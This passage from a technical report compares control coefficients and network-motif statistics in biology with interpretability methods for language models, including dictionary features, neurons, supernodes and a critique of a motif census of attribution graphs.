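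The team then sampled connections and estimated how much each one improves the model's predictions. By this measure, 2.43 percent of the connections provide 90 percent of the total benefit, and 13.6 percent provide 99 percent. The benefit is highly concentrated, but 2.43 percent of 331 million is still about 8 million connections, more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the count is this high because of the choice of units, since the same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another.

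### The effective number of features

Any count of important features depends on a threshold. A statistic that economists use to measure how concentrated a market is avoids this choice. The application to control coefficients and the examples below are original. The effective number of features is

N_eff = (C_1 + ... + C_n)² / (C_1² + ... + C_n²)

If k features have equal nonzero coefficients and the rest have coefficients of zero, N_eff equals k. In the two-feature circuit, both coefficients are 0.75, so N_eff is 1.5² / (0.75² + 0.75²) = 2. For the three glycolysis enzymes with measured coefficients of 0.72, 0.11 and 0.13, N_eff is 1.7.

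Negative coefficients can make the effective number too low because they cancel positive ones in its numerator but not in its denominator. Two features with coefficients of 1 and -0.9 would have an effective number of 0.006, although both matter. With live normalisation, the coefficients of all the contributions to the residual stream add up to 0, so their effective number would always be 0. Using absolute values avoids the cancellation and gives 1.99 for the pair.

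A more serious problem is that the statistic changes with the dictionary. Suppose a larger dictionary splits feature A into two equal halves that have the same effect and act in parallel. Each half has a coefficient of 0.375, so together they have as much control as A did, and the total is still 1.5. But the effective number rises from 2 to 2.67, even though the model hasn't changed.

A dictionary can also represent A twice, with a feature in one layer whose only effect is to activate a copy of itself in the next. Removing either copy breaks the same paths, so each has a coefficient of 0.75, and both the effective number and the total rise.

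| How the dictionary represents A | Coefficients | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | A: 0.75; B: 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two halves side by side | A: 0.375 and 0.375; B: 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.67 |
| Two copies in succession | A: 0.75 and 0.75; B: 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |

Per-layer transcoders often produce successive copies of a feature, as in the chain of Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this happens because the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer in many models, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop newer contributions from drowning it out. The cross-layer graph merges the copies, which makes it simpler but may make it less faithful. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and features for the two places then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph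 did not show this.

### Enzymes are fixed, but features are not

The main difference between control analysis in biology and in language models is how the parts being studied are identified. An enzyme is a molecule with its own gene, so two laboratories that study the same pathway will find the same enzymes in it, even if they disagree about where the pathway ends. Features come from a dictionary that researchers train, so they depend on the dictionary's size, design and training run.

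Dictionary size matters because larger dictionaries tend to split general features into more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the transcoder grew.

This kind of splitting can be invisible on a single prompt. Suppose that two specific features replace A, each on half of the prompts. Every prompt still has an effective number of 2, but the coefficients averaged over all the prompts are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.75, which give an effective number of 2.67. Control will therefore appear more widely spread in averages over a dataset than on single prompts, even if the model works the same way throughout.

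A feature can also take over part of another feature's role, which researchers call absorption. In a dictionary with separate features for New York and Los Angeles, a "U.S. cities" feature may fail to activate on those two cities. The "U.S. cities" feature would then have a control coefficient of zero on a prompt about New York, although one would expect it to matter from its label.

Even the random starting point of training affects which features are found. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30 percent were shared between runs. If a feature appears in only one run, its coefficient is hard to interpret as a fact about the model.

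Readable features don't necessarily reflect anything a network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual statistical methods found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

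Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against. For control coefficients, this would mean repeating the calculation with several dictionaries and reporting how much the answer varies. Running the same calculation on a randomised network would show how concentrated the coefficients are when there is no learned circuit.

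### The case for returning to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems. They are part of the trained model, so researchers who study the same model have the same list of neurons, much as biologists have the same list of enzymes. Using neurons also adds no reconstruction error. The long-standing objection to them is that single neurons respond to unrelated things, but several researchers challenged this objection in late 2026.

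*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90 percent of these positive and negative sides have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In Cammarata's view, functions that seem unrelated often develop from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

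The essay is, by its own description, a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how one counts a neuron's functions. A researcher could count a neuron that responds to two closely related idioms in different languages as having one function or two. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes, because these tend to add more loosely related topics.

A better-controlled test looks at what neurons output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two topics that seem unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in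 both cases.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Control over a fact is therefore spread out, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to it. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

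Even if neurons have clear jobs and readable outputs, we still have to test how many of them a model needs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose layers choose among many small MLPs, or experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The team also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which let another model distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, passages where a neuron fires from random text.

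inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of a 2.9 percent rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in the three other families of conventional models too, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

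The original figure of 7.8 percent for the Qwen model also leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert's neurons included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule. This suggests that a complete description of a large model's work on even one token would be enormous. It doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which is about what neurons mean and not how many there are.

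The figure of 286,000 neurons from the tests of loss is far larger than the 200 that were enough for subject-verb agreement, partly because the tests use different behaviour scores. Keeping the loss low on ordinary text requires every kind of prediction to stay accurate, while the agreement test measures only the difference between two logits. The tests also used different replacement values for neurons outside the circuit. The agreement test kept these neurons at their average activity on similar sentences, so they could still supply everything those sentences have in common, while the tests of loss set them to zero. A claim that a model's computation is sparse means little without the behaviour score and the replacement values.

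### Control over groups

Some biological systems also have too many parts to study one at a time. In 1990, Brown, Hafner and Brand introduced top-down control analysis, which divides a system into a few large blocks and measures the control of each block. In mitochondria, one block of reactions builds a difference in proton concentration and charge across a membrane, a second uses this difference to make ATP, and a third lets protons leak back. The blocks affect one another mainly through the difference, which acts as an intermediate substance.

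The experimenter measures each block's elasticity by changing the shared intermediate and recording how the block's rate responds. The blocks' control coefficients then follow from the same two theorems as for single enzymes. A supply block and a consuming block with the same elasticities as the two enzymes in the earlier pathway would have flux control coefficients of 2/3 and 1/3, however many enzymes each block contains.

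Small-change coefficients add within a block. Increasing every enzyme in the supply block by one percent raises the flux by the sum of the separate effects, so the enzymes' coefficients must add up to 2/3. The same argument applies to any group of features. If one common gain h multiplies all the activations in a group, then

C_group = sum of C_i over the features in the group

This partly addresses the problem of arbitrary dictionaries. When a larger dictionary splits feature A into two halves side by side, the coefficient for the group stays at 0.75. The group's control can therefore be comparable between dictionaries even when no single feature's control is, if researchers can identify the same group in both.

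The answer is only partial because adding coefficients counts successive copies of a feature more than once. The two copies of A in the earlier table have a combined coefficient of 1.5, although they function as one feature. Adding coefficients for enzymes doesn't cause this double counting. In the resistor model with resistances of 5, 3 and 2, replacing the first step with two steps of 2.5 gives each new step a coefficient of 0.25, so their sum is still the original 0.5.

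For features, one can apply the gain only to signals that leave the group. A change then passes through the internal connections without being multiplied again, and the group's coefficient returns to 0.75. If A and B form one group, the coefficient is 1, because the whole score leaves the group exactly once. A path that leaves the group and later re-enters it still counts more than once, so it helps to choose groups with few such paths.

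Error nodes can form groups of their own. If a dictionary captures only three-quarters of A's signal, an error node supplies the rest, and the coefficient of 0.75 splits into 0.5625 for the feature and 0.1875 for the error. Reporting both shows how much control the dictionary does not capture. The sum does not predict the effect of removing a whole group, because it describes only small changes and misses backups that respond to large ones.

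Ameisen and colleagues already combine features into groups called supernodes. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts or letter cases. The team treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three promoted the same later features. To calculate the connection between two supernodes, they add up the source group's share of the input to each target feature. They then average over the target features, giving more weight to those that receive more of their input from outside their own group.

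Biologists choose metabolic blocks that interact through as few substances as possible. Ameisen and colleagues instead group features into supernodes by their similar roles on a particular prompt, and generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other. Adding up control coefficients overcounts when members promote each other, so supernodes need the version that applies the gain only to outgoing signals.

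The grouping also depends on human judgement. The team tried clustering features automatically, but no method reproduced all the groups they needed. Group sizes also vary. On the acronym prompt, the "say D_" supernode had six features and the "say _A" supernode had only one. Reversing the activity of the "say _A" feature barely changed the answer, but setting it to minus five times its normal value had a clear effect.

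Features that look alike may differ greatly in how much control they have over a model's output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, describes two features that were active when a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green" in similar contexts and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

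Their connections to later features explained the difference. The feature that had had no effect mostly fed features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The other feature fed a wider range of features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green".

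To see whether such connections are useful more generally, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

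| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text and the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| That text and its strongest later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The text that activates a feature, the usual basis for its label, was barely better than guessing. A feature's connections to later features helped more than the words it promotes, but even with all the information, the right feature's average position among four candidates would be 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the examples are a reason not to form supernodes from labels alone. The hexadecimal feature could easily end up in a "green" supernode for the question about grass, where it would make the group larger without adding to its control.

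## How network motifs are found and what they show in biology

Control coefficients measure how strongly each part of a system affects its output. Network motif analysis needs less information because it uses only which parts act on which. This suited geneticists in the early 2000s, who knew many of the connections between genes in a few organisms but had few measurements of their strength.

### Counting feedforward loops in *E. coli*

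The standard example is gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and switch other genes on or off. Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) drew the known interactions as a network in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*. Each node is an operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the cell transcribes together. An edge runs from X to Y if X codes for a transcription factor that regulates Y. Later that year, Milo and colleagues compared this network with others from biology and engineering. Their version leaves out operons that regulate themselves and has 424 nodes and 519 edges.

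Researchers first choose a pattern size, usually three or four nodes. A program then finds every connected group of that many nodes and records its pattern. In *E. coli*, this search found 40 feedforward loops, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z.

Whether 40 is a lot depends on how many would occur by chance, so the next step is to generate random networks for comparison. According to the supplement to Milo's paper, the program picks two edges at random, X1 → Y1 and X2 → Y2, and swaps their targets to give X1 → Y2 and X2 → Y1. It skips the swap if either new edge already exists. After many swaps the wiring is random, but every node still has its original numbers of incoming and outgoing edges.

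Keeping these numbers matters because a few transcription factors regulate very many operons, which creates feedforward loops by chance. By a simple calculation, 519 edges placed completely at random among 424 nodes would form about 1.8 loops on average. The swapped networks had 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.

The Z-score expresses the difference in standard deviations:

Z = (count in the real network - average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

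The rounded figures give (40 - 7)/3 = 11. Milo and colleagues report 10, presumably because they used the unrounded mean and standard deviation.

They counted a pattern as a motif if it met three criteria, none of which used the Z-score. Fewer than 1 percent of random networks could have at least as many copies of the pattern as the real network, a share they estimated from 1,000 random networks. The pattern also had to occur at least four times with completely different nodes, and its count had to exceed the random average by more than 10 percent. For four-node patterns, the random networks also kept the real network's counts of three-node patterns. Otherwise, a four-node pattern might qualify only because it contained a common three-node one.

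The feedforward loop was the only three-node motif in *E. coli*. It was also the only one in yeast, which had 70 of these loops compared with an average of 11 in random networks.

### Sixteen three-node patterns

Two nodes can be connected in four ways: no edge, an edge in one direction, an edge in the other, or edges in both. Three nodes form three pairs, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible arrangements. Many of these differ only in how the nodes are labeled, which leaves 16 distinct patterns. Three of the 16 leave at least one node unconnected, so Milo and colleagues searched for the other 13.

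Sociologists used this list before biologists did, to study friendships and other social ties. In their code, three digits give the number of pairs with edges in both directions, in one direction and in neither, and a letter separates patterns that have the same digits. Five of the connected patterns have no two-way edges:

| Pattern | Edges | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B, B → C | 021C |
| Fan-out | A → B, A → C | 021D |
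| Fan-in | A → C, B → C | 021U |
| Feedforward loop | A → B, B → C, A → C | 030T |
| Cycle | A → B, B → C, C → A | 030C |

Each group of three nodes counts towards only one pattern. A feedforward loop contains a chain, a fan-out and a fan-in, but the program does not count these separately.

This makes the counts depend on one another. The number of two-step paths through a node is its number of incoming edges times its number of outgoing edges, which swapping does not change. The numbers of pairs of edges that leave or enter the same node are also fixed. In a network without two-way edges, it follows that

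chains + feedforward loops + 3 × cycles = constant

fan-outs + feedforward loops = constant

fan-ins + feedforward loops = constant

If there are no cycles either, a swap adds exactly one chain, one fan-out and one fan-in for every feedforward loop it destroys. The *E. coli* network has no cycles, and its randomised versions have very few. It has an excess of 33 feedforward loops, so it has a shortage of about 33 of each of the other three patterns, with Z-scores close to -10. The Z-scores for the four patterns therefore amount to a single finding.

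Ginoza and Mugler measured such correlations in *Network motifs come in sets* (2009). As they randomised the *E. coli* and yeast networks, the counts of three patterns rose together while a fourth fell. *Motifs in Triadic Random Graphs based on Steiner Triple Systems* (2013) looked across many separate networks and found most, but not all, of the same correlations. Ginoza and Mugler don't think the correlations invalidate the known motifs, and they note that *E. coli* has more feedforward loops than random networks generated in almost any common way.

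### Comparing networks of different sizes

Z-scores tend to be higher in larger networks. Milo and colleagues analysed three electronic circuits of the same type, with 122, 252 and 512 nodes. These contained 10, 20 and 40 three-node cycles, while the average in randomised networks stayed at about 1. The Z-scores were 9, 18 and 38, although the number of cycles per node was about the same in each circuit.

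The significance profile removes this effect by dividing each Z-score by the overall size of the set:

SP_i = Z_i / √(Z_1² + Z_2² + ... + Z_n²)

For example, Z-scores of 9 and -12 become 0.6 and -0.8, and so do 18 and -24. *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004) used these profiles to group networks into families. One family included the transcription networks of microorganisms. Another included protein signalling networks, the gene networks that guide development, and the wiring of neurons. Networks of links between web pages had profiles similar to those of social networks.

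The profile discards both the size of the network and the strength of the evidence. Z-scores of 0.3 and -0.4 become 0.6 and -0.8, although neither would be significant. Two similar profiles are weaker evidence of a shared design than they seem, because the counts used to calculate them are not independent.

### A filter for brief signals

Milo and colleagues suggested that motifs reflect what a network does. Feedforward loops were common in networks that process information, such as gene and neural networks, but under-represented in food webs, which carry energy. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* later made the stronger claim that motifs in *E. coli* act as building blocks, each with its own information-processing task.

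The best-supported example is the coherent feedforward loop, in which X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its indirect effect through Y. In *E. coli*, 34 of the 40 feedforward loops (85 percent) are coherent, compared with 64 percent in Shen-Orr and colleagues' random networks.

Suppose X activates Y, and Z needs both X and Y, which engineers call an AND gate. When a signal switches X on, the cell starts to make protein Y, but Z stays off until enough Y has accumulated. If the signal ends before then, Z never switches on. When a longer signal ends, X switches off and production of Z stops at once. The loop therefore does not respond to brief signals but still shuts down quickly.

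Shen-Orr and colleagues modelled this with two equations:

dY/dt = F(X) - Y

dZ/dt = F(X) × F(Y) - Z

F is 1 if its input is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and time is measured in protein lifetimes. After X switches on, Y rises as 1 - e^(-t) and reaches 0.5 after 0.69 lifetimes. A signal that lasts 0.5 lifetimes raises Y only to 0.39, so the cell makes no Z. A signal that lasts 2 lifetimes gives the cell 1.31 lifetimes to make Z, which reaches 73 percent of its maximum.

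If either input is enough to activate Z (an OR gate), the delay moves to the other end of the signal. Z switches on at once, but after X switches off it stays on until Y has decayed below the threshold. Solving the equations for each circuit, with Y at its maximum when the signal ends, gives these delays:

| Circuit | Delay in switching on | Delay in switching off |
|---|---|---|
| X acts on Z directly | 0 | 0 |
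| X acts on Z only through Y | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Feedforward loop with an AND gate | 0.69 | 0 |
| Feedforward loop with an OR gate | 0 | 0.69 |

The two feedforward loops have the same wiring, and all their edges are activating, yet they behave in opposite ways. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* similarly attributes the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between its routes and the logic that combines them at Z, neither of which a wiring diagram shows. A transformer's forward pass has nothing like the gradual accumulation of a protein, so a feedforward loop of features could not filter out brief signals in this way, even with an AND gate.

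Experiments confirm that real loops can behave like the model. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested the system that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. In this loop, X and Y are the transcription factors Crp and AraC, and Z is a set of genes for using the sugar. They raised or lowered cAMP, the molecule that activates Crp, in sudden steps and tracked the response with a fluorescent protein. The system responded quickly to steps in one direction and with a delay to steps in the other, as the AND-gate model predicts.

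This is strong evidence about one loop, but it cannot show that the other 39 work the same way, and at least one coherent loop in *E. coli* does not. Kalir, Mangan and Alon (2005), in *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression*, studied the genes for flagella, the filaments the bacterium uses to swim. The effects of this loop's two inputs add up, and the loop keeps the genes active for longer.

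### Choosing the right random networks

The most influential criticism of motif statistics concerns the random networks used for comparison. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in a comment on Milo's two papers, argued that a pattern can be more common than in these networks for reasons unrelated to its function. They especially criticised the results for the worm *C. elegans*, in which neurons tend to connect to their neighbours. The random networks are made by swapping edges without regard to distance, which removes this local clustering.

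To show the effect, they placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to be connected. No rule favoured any pattern, but when they compared this network with 2,000 randomised versions, the feedforward loop and two four-node patterns all had Z-scores above 2. Milo and colleagues had highlighted the same three patterns in the worm.

The way a network grows can have a similar effect. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also built networks by adding one node at a time, with new nodes more likely to connect to those that already had many connections. Feedforward loops were always significantly over-represented when edges ran from older nodes to newer ones, and significantly under-represented when edge directions were random.

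Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) published a response alongside the comment. Results in their earlier papers already counted against a purely spatial explanation. For example, they had sorted networks into families, and the wiring of neurons was in a different family from geometric networks, in which position determines the connections. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues, however, thought their grid reproduced the worm's three-node profile reasonably well.

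The other result is that cycles are not among the worm's motifs. A triangle of one-way edges can be directed in eight ways, of which two are cycles and six are feedforward loops. If the directions were random, local clustering would increase both patterns, so cycles should be over-represented too. Distance alone therefore seems insufficient to explain the motifs. But if connections also tended to run from sensory neurons towards motor neurons, there would be fewer cycles, and the worm could have an excess of feedforward loops without selection for the loop itself.

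The criticism is less damaging for *E. coli*, which has nearly six times as many feedforward loops as the average in randomized networks, while the worm has 125 against an average of 90. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also say that a spatial model would be unsuitable for transcription networks. Others have still tried one, and found that the bi-fan, a four-node pattern in which two regulators act on the same two targets, was the most prevalent motif in *E. coli* and yeast.

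### By-products of evolution

Even a real excess need not mean that natural selection favoured the pattern. Genes sometimes duplicate along with the DNA that controls them, and the copy then has the same regulators as the original. *Dynamic Changes in Subgraph Preference Profiles of Crucial Transcription Factors* suggests that duplication alone may explain why so many groups of genes have a single shared regulator, another pattern on Shen-Orr's list of motifs. Duplicating the last gene in a feedforward loop would also create a second loop with the same X and Y.

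The 40 loops in *E. coli* belong to only 22 systems, so they are not 40 independent cases. However, Milo and colleagues point out that the motifs appear in sets of genes that are not related by descent. Duplication could add loops within a system, but it less easily explains why unrelated systems have them.

*What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* examined individual motifs instead of total counts and found some much less surprising than others. The feedforward loops that looked adaptive were those in which Y regulates few genes. Even these might have been selected for something other than information processing. The study also notes that selection could have preserved every edge in a loop without acting on the loop as a unit.

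### One wiring pattern, several behaviours

Ingram, Stumpf and Stark stated the objection about function most directly in the title of their 2006 paper, *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*. They modelled five variants of the bi-fan, based on examples in yeast, with about 30 differential equations each. When both regulators were active at a steady level or one was switched off, one variant passed each input to a different target, another had a target that needed both inputs, and a third had a target that needed only one. These last two had the same wiring and only activating edges. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour, and that researchers need to measure the strengths of the interactions or record how the genes respond over time.

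The same problem affects the feedforward loop, even when the gate is known. In *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026) varied how tightly X and Y bind to the DNA that controls Z. Over much of the range, the loop with an AND gate delayed switching on but not switching off. At some binding strengths it didn't noticeably delay either, and at some extreme values it delayed only switching off.

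Wiring still imposes some limits. Yang and colleagues proved that, in their model, a loop in which every edge activates can delay the average response but never speed it up, compared with a similar circuit in which X doesn't regulate Y. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, also defend a link between structure and function, but they define function more abstractly. They treat genes as on-off switches and show that the wiring of a three-node motif determines general properties of its behaviour, such as how varied its repeating cycles can be. This is much weaker than the claim that a particular motif filters out brief signals.

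### The current state of the debate

Researchers still disagree about motifs. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, a 2026 review, defines them as functionally significant and gives each its own role in processing information. *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* argues that the usual statistical methods rest on incorrect assumptions, which casts doubt on discoveries based on them. The original method remains in use. For example, *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) trains neural networks to estimate Z-scores but still compares each network with random networks that preserve each node's number of edges.

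Some researchers have developed more realistic comparisons. *Behavioural variation among workers promotes feed-forward loops in a simulated insect colony* simulates ants moving around a nest, where ants that usually stay at opposite ends rarely meet. Others study how motifs fit together. In *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018) found that how feedforward loops connect to one another varies greatly between types of network, and that these connections help predict which nodes are functionally important.

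The excess of feedforward loops in *E. coli* is well established, and so is the behaviour of the few loops that researchers have tested in living cells. But the excess is weak evidence of what the loops do. The evidence that the arabinose loop filters its input came from changing the signal and measuring the response, and it would be just as convincing if *E. coli* had only one feedforward loop.

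## Motif counts in attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic noticed feedforward loops in attribution graphs before anyone had counted them. In their 2025 case studies, they noted that one feature often influences another through several paths of different lengths. One example was the loop from Dallas to Austin through Texas. In the same circuit, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features each raised the logit of "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" features. All these effects are positive, so the loops are coherent.

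Without random graphs for comparison, this observation could not establish that the loops were more common than chance.

### A census of 99 graphs

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a tool called circuit-motifs in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, a newsletter from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Michael J. Kenney wrote the tool to apply the biologists' motif method to any attribution graph in Neuronpedia's format.

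Kenney ran the tool on 99 graphs from the platform, sorted into nine categories such as arithmetic, code, factual recall and safety. The graphs had 24 to 433 nodes. In each graph, the tool counted every three-node pattern and compared the counts with those in 1,000 randomly rewired versions.

| Pattern | Result | Mean Z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | More common than chance in all 99 graphs | +25.7 |
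| Chain (A → B → C) | More common in 97% of graphs | +19.8 |
| Five patterns that include a two-way edge | Less common in 99 to 100% of graphs | -15 to -17 |
| Cycle | Less common in 98% of graphs; none found | not given |

Kenney describes the chain in one place as A sending to both B and C, which is a fan-out. But Kenney also gives it the code 021C, which means A → B → C in the network software igraph, so the table uses that definition.

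Nobody appears to have replicated the study. An online forum automatically rejected Kenney's write-up under its rule against heavily AI-assisted text, but that is not evidence that the numbers are wrong. The numbers themselves are a more specific reason for caution.

### Did the random graphs keep layer order?

Ameisen and colleagues specify that every edge into a feature in an attribution graph comes from an earlier layer and from the same or an earlier token, so cycles and two-way edges are impossible. Kenney states that the random graphs obeyed the same rule about layers and also kept each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. The reported Z-scores are incompatible with that description.

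If the random graphs had kept layer order, none of them could have contained a two-way edge. The real count, the random average and the standard deviation would all be 0, so the Z-score would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A Z-score of -15 is possible only if the random graphs contained many two-way edges.

The chain counts support the same conclusion. As in the *E. coli* network, each extra loop in an ordered graph means one fewer chain, so the two Z-scores would have to be exact opposites. Kenney instead found that both patterns were far more common than expected by chance. This can happen when the random graphs contain cycles and two-way edges, which use up some of the two-step paths that would otherwise form chains and loops.

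The program should reject any swap that creates an edge from a later layer to an earlier one. For example, if it picks one edge from layer 2 to layer 5 and another from layer 6 to layer 9, swapping their targets would give an edge from 2 to 9 and a backward edge from 6 to 5.

### How much layer order explains

The calculations below, which are original to this report, show how many feedforward loops layer order produces by itself. They use the size of one of Kenney's graphs, which has 69 nodes and 876 edges. That graph comes from a prompt asking how to make a bomb, which the model refused to answer.

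First suppose that the nodes have a fixed order and that edges always run from earlier nodes to later ones, but are otherwise random. There are 69 × 68 / 2 = 2,346 pairs of nodes, so the chance that any pair has an edge is

p = 876 / 2,346 = 0.373

There are 52,394 ways to choose three nodes. If all three pairs have edges, the order guarantees that they form a feedforward loop. The expected number of loops is

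52,394 × p³ = 2,728

Now suppose that the edges can run in either direction. There are twice as many possible edges, so each exists with probability q = 0.187. In a feedforward loop, each pair must have an edge in one direction and none in the other, which has probability q(1 - q) = 0.152 for a given direction. Of the eight ways to direct the three edges, six give a loop and two give a cycle. The expected number of loops is

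52,394 × 6 × 0.152³ = 1,101

The ordered graph has about 2.5 times as many feed-forward loops as the unordered one. Ordering prevents triangles from being cycles, which raises the count by a factor of 1.33, and prevents two edges from joining the same pair of nodes, which raises it by a further factor of 1.86.

Even an imperfect ordering makes cycles less common. *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks* (2025) uses random graphs in which each edge follows a fixed order with probability d. Under this rule, a triangle is a cycle with probability d(1 - d). This is 25 percent when the directions are random (d = 0.5), 9 percent when d = 0.9, and zero when every edge follows the order (d = 1).

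For unordered graphs with 876 edges, the standard deviation of the loop count is about 75, so a random ordered graph's excess would give it a Z-score of about 22. Kenney reports a Z-score of 19.0 for the real graph, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because Kenney's random graphs also kept each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing edges.

Keeping those numbers preserves part of the order, because the earliest nodes have mostly outgoing edges and the latest have mostly incoming ones. To estimate the effect, let x and y be two nodes' positions in the order, from 0 for the first node to 1 for the last. In a large network with these edge counts but no enforced order, the chance of an edge from x to y is roughly 2p(1 - x)y. Averaging over all positions gives the last column below.

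| Pattern | Random graph with layer order | Unordered, same number of edges | Unordered, same edges in and out of each node (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loops | 2,728 | 1,101 | 1,900 |
| Chains | 4,577 | 4,794 | 3,300 |
| Fan-outs | 4,577 | 2,397 | 4,400 |
| Fan-ins | 4,577 | 2,397 | 4,400 |
| Cycles | 0 | 367 | 100 |
| Two-way edges | 0 | 82 | 40 |

Compared with the last column, a random graph with layer order has about 40 percent more loops and chains, about the same number of fan-ins and fan-outs, and no cycles. Kenney found a similar pattern in the Dallas graph, where loops and chains were enriched and fan-ins were near chance. Most of the main result could therefore arise because information in a transformer moves forwards.

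The bomb graph fits less well. Its chains had a Z-score of only 7.9, and its fan-ins were less common than expected by chance. Extra loops lower both counts, so this graph may have somewhat more loops than layer order alone would produce. Testing this would require comparing its counts with those of random graphs that preserve layer order.

The calculation assumes that any earlier node can affect any later one. Features in the same layer cannot affect each other, but dividing the 69 nodes evenly among ten layers lowers the expected number of loops by only about 1 percent. The rule about token positions matters more. If a node's position in the text were unrelated to its layer, the ratio would rise from 2.5 to about 3.3, because the same number of edges would have to fit among fewer permitted pairs of nodes.

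### Why the profiles look alike

Kenney also compared the categories using significance profiles, which remove the effect of graph size. Raw Z-scores for feedforward loops had a correlation of 0.86 with the number of edges, but the correlation disappeared after this adjustment. The average profiles of the nine categories were very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998. Kenney interprets this similarity as a structural backbone common to all the tasks.

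But the impossible patterns make up much of each profile. If a profile includes only the loop, the chain and the five two-way patterns, with the average Z-scores above and -16 for each two-way pattern, the two-way patterns account for 55 percent of its squared length. A second graph with the same scores, but with the loop and chain values exchanged, would still have a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the first.

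Kenney found that scores for 11 of the 16 patterns varied significantly across task categories, and that creative writing had the weakest excess of feedforward loops. Kenney treats the differences for particular tasks as descriptive, since the categories were coarse and some contained few graphs.

In a check on a single prompt, Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had similar motif profiles, with cosine similarities from 0.86 to 0.91. All three are transformers, so layer order would produce some of this agreement regardless of what they had learned.

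### Thresholds and repeated features

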